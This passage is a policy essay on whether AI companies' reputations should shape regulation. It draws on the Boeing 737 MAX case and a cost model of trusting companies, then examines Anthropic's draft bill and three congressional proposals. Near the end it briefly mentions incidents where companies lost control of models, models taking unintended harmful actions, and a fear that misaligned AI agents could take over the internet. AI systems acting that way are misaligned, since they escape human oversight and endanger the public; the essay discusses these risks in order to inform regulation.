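Boeing's good reputation outlasted the qualities that had earned it. For decades airlines and regulators regarded Boeing as a company run by engineers, and the generation of 737s before the MAX was among the safest airliners in service. Boeing merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 and moved its headquarters away from its Seattle engineers in 2001. *Flying Blind* (2021), by the journalist Peter Robison, describes how executives came to care more about costs and the share price. In 2011, after Airbus began to win orders for a more efficient plane, Boeing quickly launched the MAX in response. Its engineers added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and the company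 left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Some insiders could see trouble before outsiders did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its planes. Congressional investigators later found a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

A good reputation can make people explain away bad news. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, many observers looked first at the airline, Lion Air, which had a poor safety record. Investigators did find faults in its maintenance. FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019. Nine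 days later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

Klein and Leffler's condition would have predicted that Boeing would be very careful, because it had an enormous amount to lose. Boeing estimated the direct cost of the 737 MAX crisis at about $20 billion. But the condition assumes that somebody compares the gain from cutting corners with the value of the company's reputation. Probably nobody at Boeing ever made that comparison, because people in different departments made many smaller decisions that each seemed tolerable.

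Customers also had few alternatives, because Airbus had years of orders to fill. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAX planes in December 2020, two weeks after the FAA cleared the model to fly again. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, after workers had failed to put back the bolts that held it.

Boeing's staff survey gave cause for concern in 2016, when its accident record was still reassuring, so an outsider needed the survey to predict how the company would behave. AI companies could let embedded evaluators run a similar survey, asking safety staff whether they feel free to object to a release, and publish the results every year.

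## Whether a company's reputation should count in judging a policy

Even if outsiders knew exactly how careful each AI company was, lawmakers would still have to decide what to do with that knowledge. They could use it in three ways:

- They could judge a bill by who supports it, and assume that a bill is good because a careful company backs it.
- They could judge a bill by which company it would help, and favour a rule because it would put a careful company ahead of its rivals.
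- They could write a bill that treats companies differently according to their records, for example by inspecting some of them less often.

An argument against one of these uses of reputation may not apply to the others. In 2016 it would have been a mistake for the FAA to relax its checks on Boeing because of the company's good name, but Boeing's engineers could still have given the agency useful advice about a proposed safety rule.

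### Four premises and their objections

The argument against relying on reputation starts from the premise that a company's people, procedures and incentives produce its conduct. Outsiders who accept this may still need reputation as a summary, because they can't see most of these things. A legislature needs it less, because it can require evaluators on site, protection for staff who object, and a safety committee that doesn't answer to the chief executive. It then needs reputation only for what it can't inspect or put in a statute, such as whether junior researchers feel able to disagree with their managers.

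The argument also assumes that people, procedures and incentives change, but they may change too slowly to matter. A law needed for five years, for example, can safely rely on a company that will stay careful for ten. Companies' promises, at least, seem to change faster than that. Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause lasted 29 months, and OpenAI's framework was 16 months old when the company added its clause about rivals. But a company can weaken a promise without becoming careless, and nobody has good data on how often careful AI companies become careless.

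Another premise is that all AI companies face strong pressures. Since they all do, the most careful company today may still be the most careful in five years. Knowing this would help a customer choose between companies, but a lawmaker needs to know whether any of them is careful enough. Even Anthropic, which ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's summer AI Safety Index, got only a C+.

Finally, a policy still applies after the company has changed. Legislatures can amend laws or give them an expiry date, but amending them is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress can take to act. An expiry date is risky too, because a deadlocked Congress might let the protection lapse.

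These premises are a good reason not to leave a decision to a company for many years. They are a much weaker reason to oppose a lighter inspection schedule that a regulator can withdraw next month. They hardly apply to endorsements, since lawmakers can weigh a company's reasons for supporting a bill as soon as it gives them.

### When trust costs less than a rule

Suppose lawmakers can either leave release decisions to a company that is careful today or impose a fixed rule. Leaving the decisions to the company causes no losses while it stays careful, but losses of 100 a year once it turns careless. The rule causes losses of 30 a year either way. At the start of each year, a careful company has a 10% chance of turning careless permanently.

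expected cost of trust in year t = 100 × (1 − 0.9^t)

This gives a cost of 10 in the first year, 19 in the second, 27 in the third and 34 in the fourth, when trusting the company starts to cost more than the rule. Because trust costs less in the first three years, its total cost doesn't exceed the rule's until the seventh year (230 against 210). If lawmakers expect to rewrite the law within six years, they should trust the company.

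The answer depends heavily on how often companies turn careless:

| Yearly chance of turning careless | First year in which trust costs more | First year in which its total cost is higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18th | 37th |
| 5% | 7th | 14th |
| 10% | 4th | 7th |
| 20% | 2nd | 3rd |

Whether trust is the better choice also depends on how much the rule costs. If a clumsy rule cost 60 a year, trusting the company would cost less until the ninth year, even with a 10% chance of change.

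The example so far assumes that nobody reacts when the company turns careless. If lawmakers instead notice after one careless year and impose the rule, the expected cost of trust is 10 in the first year and 12 in the second, and it never reaches the rule's cost of 30. Trust costs less than the rule in every year as long as lawmakers step in after no more than three careless years. Noticing carelessness may require inspections, but if these cost 5 a year, trusting an inspected company costs 15 in the first year, half as much as the rule.

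This reasoning fails if a single careless year can do enormous harm. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected harm from trusting the company is 100 in the first year, and noticing the carelessness afterwards is too late to prevent it. Trust would then be better only if the company's yearly chance of turning careless was below 3%. Lawmakers can therefore trust a company much more readily about small, visible failures than about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

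### Reasons to count a good record

Regulators in other fields often treat companies according to how they behave. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom, with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. If the company reforms, the regulator moves back down.

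Ayres and Braithwaite argued that this works better than treating every company as a potential criminal, which makes willing companies resentful, or as a potential partner, which lets unwilling ones cheat. Every company starts at the bottom of the pyramid, whatever its reputation, and its response to the regulator determines what happens next. But persuasion works only if the company knows that the regulator can do something worse. California can threaten little more, because its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

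Good records can also help a regulator decide where to look. Suppose it can carry out two inspections, and each has a 50% chance of finding a serious breach if there is one. Company A has a 5% chance of such a breach and company B a 20% chance. If the regulator inspects each company once, it would miss an average of 0.125 breaches. If it inspects B twice and A never, it would miss an average of 0.10. This advantage disappears if A becomes less careful because it knows it won't be inspected, and its chance of a breach rises to 7.5%. The American nuclear regulator avoids this problem by giving every reactor a basic set of inspections and adding more at plants that perform badly.

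Some licensing systems test whether applicants are fit to hold a position. British financial firms must check at least once a year that their senior managers are "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, integrity and reputation. An AI law could use a similar test for the executives who decide whether to release a model. This would fit the premise that a company's conduct comes from its people, because a new chief executive would have to pass the test even if the company kept its name.

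Lawmakers can also learn from a company's support for a bill, especially when the bill would hurt the company. A company knows better than outsiders what a safety measure would cost and whether its engineers could carry it out. If it says a measure is practical even though the measure would slow it more than its rivals, lawmakers have good reason to believe it. Its claim that a costly measure is impractical deserves much less weight.

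### Reasons to leave it out

A company's record goes out of date. The American workplace safety agency runs a programme that exempts sites with good records from routine inspections and reviews them only every three to five years. That interval may be reasonable for a factory, but an AI company can change its policies much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in less than five months. An exemption for an AI company would have to be much shorter, and should end if the chief executive or controlling shareholder changes.

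If a rating brings lighter inspection, companies also have more reason to improve the rating than to improve the conduct it is supposed to measure. The Responsible Care programme showed how easily a label can hide poor performance.

A favoured company can also become harder to restrain. If it gets its models approved faster, it earns more and can spend more on lobbying to keep its advantage. A new company has no record, so a system based on records may treat it as worse than an established company with a mediocre one. Officials could also abuse such a system. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, I can easily imagine an administration deciding that a critic has a bad record.

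These problems are worst when lawmakers choose a policy because it would help a particular company win. Once that company had a permanent lead, nobody could punish it for breaking its word, so its reputation would predict its behaviour least well when that behaviour mattered most. This is a problem for anyone who argues that somebody will build the most powerful AI anyway, so it had better be the most careful company.

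A rule that helps careful companies because it rewards careful conduct doesn't have this flaw. If Anthropic became careless and Meta became careful, the same rule would help Meta instead.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays to explain why companies support regulation. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a respectable argument for the ban, the bootleggers profit from it, and politicians can please both groups.

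The bootleggers' support doesn't make the ban a bad law, but it is a reason to look closely at the details, because the two groups care about different parts of it. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal ended up on the same side in the late 1970s. New American power plants had to install expensive equipment to clean their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal, which was already cleaner. The rule reduced pollution in a way that protected the market for high-sulphur coal.

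People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture make two nearly opposite complaints. One is that the companies want rules so heavy that only they can afford to comply, as Aidan Gomez suggested when he called them a cartel. The other is that they want rules so light that they change nothing but let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

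Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to people who think the companies invented the danger for profit. He noted that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Others gave up a lot of money to issue warnings, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI. Alexander also showed that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology, and in 2017 he was talking about getting rival AI organisations to cooperate.

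This is a convincing reply to the claim that the warnings are fake. In Yandle's terms, Alexander shows that there are real Baptists and that some of them run AI companies. But someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer a law that is easy on his own company, perhaps without noticing the conflict. Alexander's evidence is about why people warn of danger, so it can't show whether a particular clause in a bill is a good one. He published his essay on 15 October 2026, and the next day Politico published a bill that made the question more concrete.

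### What Anthropic's draft bill provided

Anthropic had been circulating the draft bill confidentially among a few congressional offices. It was based on the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals that Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The next table lists the bill's most disputed provisions, drawing on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

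| Provision | Main objection | Anthropic's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and the companies may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results | Evaluators will compete to be cheap and undemanding | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| The department can block a model only by persuading a federal court, which owes no deference to the department or the evaluators | Some mistakes can't be undone, so the government must be able to act first | The power needs protection against abuse, but the standard of proof must not be too high to use |
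| The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | The bar is far too high | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | A dangerous model would be harder to stop than it is now | The wording was "not precise enough", and the company will revise it |

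The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim objected that, with the state laws gone, only Congress could make the rules stronger. He did credit the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress, including good security rules and ways to handle containment failures and the automation of AI research.

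The criticism of self-certified evaluators is hard to answer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but that is little help if the company has picked an evaluator that rarely finds one. The draft was weaker than what Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive, had proposed in his essay four months earlier, in June. He had wanted the testing done either by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

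The dispute over the courts is more balanced. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the proposal to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, where officials also have to go to court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas an AI company could make an irreversible mistake. He wanted the government to be able to block a model immediately and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that, under the draft, judges would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm the public.

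Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable given how the Pentagon treated it. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, two weeks without sales would cost it about $2.6 billion, and an order against a single model would cost less. A fast hearing after the order would limit that loss. A hearing before the order would protect the company better, but it would leave the public exposed in the meantime.

The draft's thresholds limited only the power to block a model, and Cimino said that they didn't remove a company's liability for the harm it caused. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, therefore went too far in writing that the draft would let models cause dozens of deaths without penalty. He also argued that the government could not have intervened over any of the summer's incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because none had caused enough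 damage. But the draft's test was about future risk, so an incident that hurt nobody could still have served as evidence. He was probably right that an "imminent" risk of $1 billion in damage would have been hard to prove.

In December, Amodei distanced himself from the text, saying that congressional offices had asked for it, he had not read it, and his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, his long record of concern about AI was a poor guide to what the bill contained, because he didn't write or check it. Companies often produce documents this way, so it makes sense to read the document before considering the reputation of the person who runs the company.

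### The same bill without the name

A lawmaker who received the draft with no author's name on it would still have seen that evaluators could certify themselves, that the court had to weigh only one side's losses, and that states would lose powers they now have. She would also have seen useful rules on security and automated research. She would probably have concluded that the bill had some good parts but should not override stronger state laws in its present form.

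She would have missed the charge of hypocrisy, which took up much of the public argument. Hashim wrote that the draft made Anthropic's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". The charge matters to people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or believe its next announcement, but it doesn't change what the bill would do.

If Meta had proposed the same draft, many of the same critics might have welcomed it as a sign that a company which refused to sign the European code now accepted outside evaluation and some power to block models. If so, the difference between that reaction and their anger at Anthropic comes from what they expected of each company, since the bill would have been equally weak in both cases.

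Knowing which company wrote a proposal helps a lawmaker decide which clauses to read most sceptically. Anthropic has said that it has met its own threshold for automated research, so rules on that subject would restrict it sooner than most of its rivals. Its support for those rules is therefore some evidence that they are practical. Its support for self-certified evaluators is weaker evidence, because they would save the company trouble.

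A company's reputation can also affect the negotiations. Mowshowitz worried that the draft would act as an anchor. If the company best known for supporting regulation asks for a weak bill, other companies can call anything stronger extreme. A lawmaker who ignored reputation completely might not anticipate this. Her best defence is to compare the bill with the strongest practical alternative, rather than with what other companies would accept.

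By late November, Amodei had changed position and proposed five principles for legislation. Two of them concerned the speed of AI development, a subject Cimino had said in October was still too new to turn into legal language.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike Anthropic's draft, none would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

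| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a company needs before release | An evaluation, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | To meet safety standards set by the government |
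| Main remaining reliance on companies | Judging how safe is safe enough | Telling evaluators what they need to know | Conduct before most of the law takes effect |

The FRONTIER Act relies on companies the most. An evaluator can report its findings, but without a binding standard, the company can answer that the risk is acceptable, and the regulator has to decide whether the danger is serious enough to block the model. The bill has changed a good deal since July, when its lead sponsor was Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a version that set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. That version varied companies' duties by size, which is easier to measure and harder to fake than their record.

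The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the company, which needs permission before releasing an advanced model. Its sponsor, Schiff, does not want to depend on the goodwill of companies that volunteer for scrutiny. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies but wrote that the law must require them at every company. He cited social media as an example of what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. A release licence alone does little about models that a company uses only internally.

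The SAFE AI Act covers that gap, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders, so even a company that cared only about money would have a reason to prevent such actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

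In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding government standards. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The FRONTIER Act clearly does not meet the coalition's demand. The coalition supports its demand by accusing the companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about incidents where they lost control of models. But lawmakers could accept the demand even if every company had behaved well, since a careful company may still have careless successors or rivals.

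Relying less on companies means relying more on the government. The SAFE AI Act would need evaluators who understand the most advanced models, and the government rarely pays enough to hire them. It would also give the Commerce Secretary considerable power over companies that the president may like or dislike. The character of whoever holds that office can change even faster than a company's, so the argument against trusting a company's reputation applies to regulators too. Courts, published reasons and outside evaluators can limit the damage a bad official does, and that part of Anthropic's case for judicial review is sound.

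The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would depend largely on companies and the auditors they hire to learn about new models. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which should help. But in September Amodei feared that a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, the most dangerous period could begin while the strictest of the three proposals still left most decisions to the companies.
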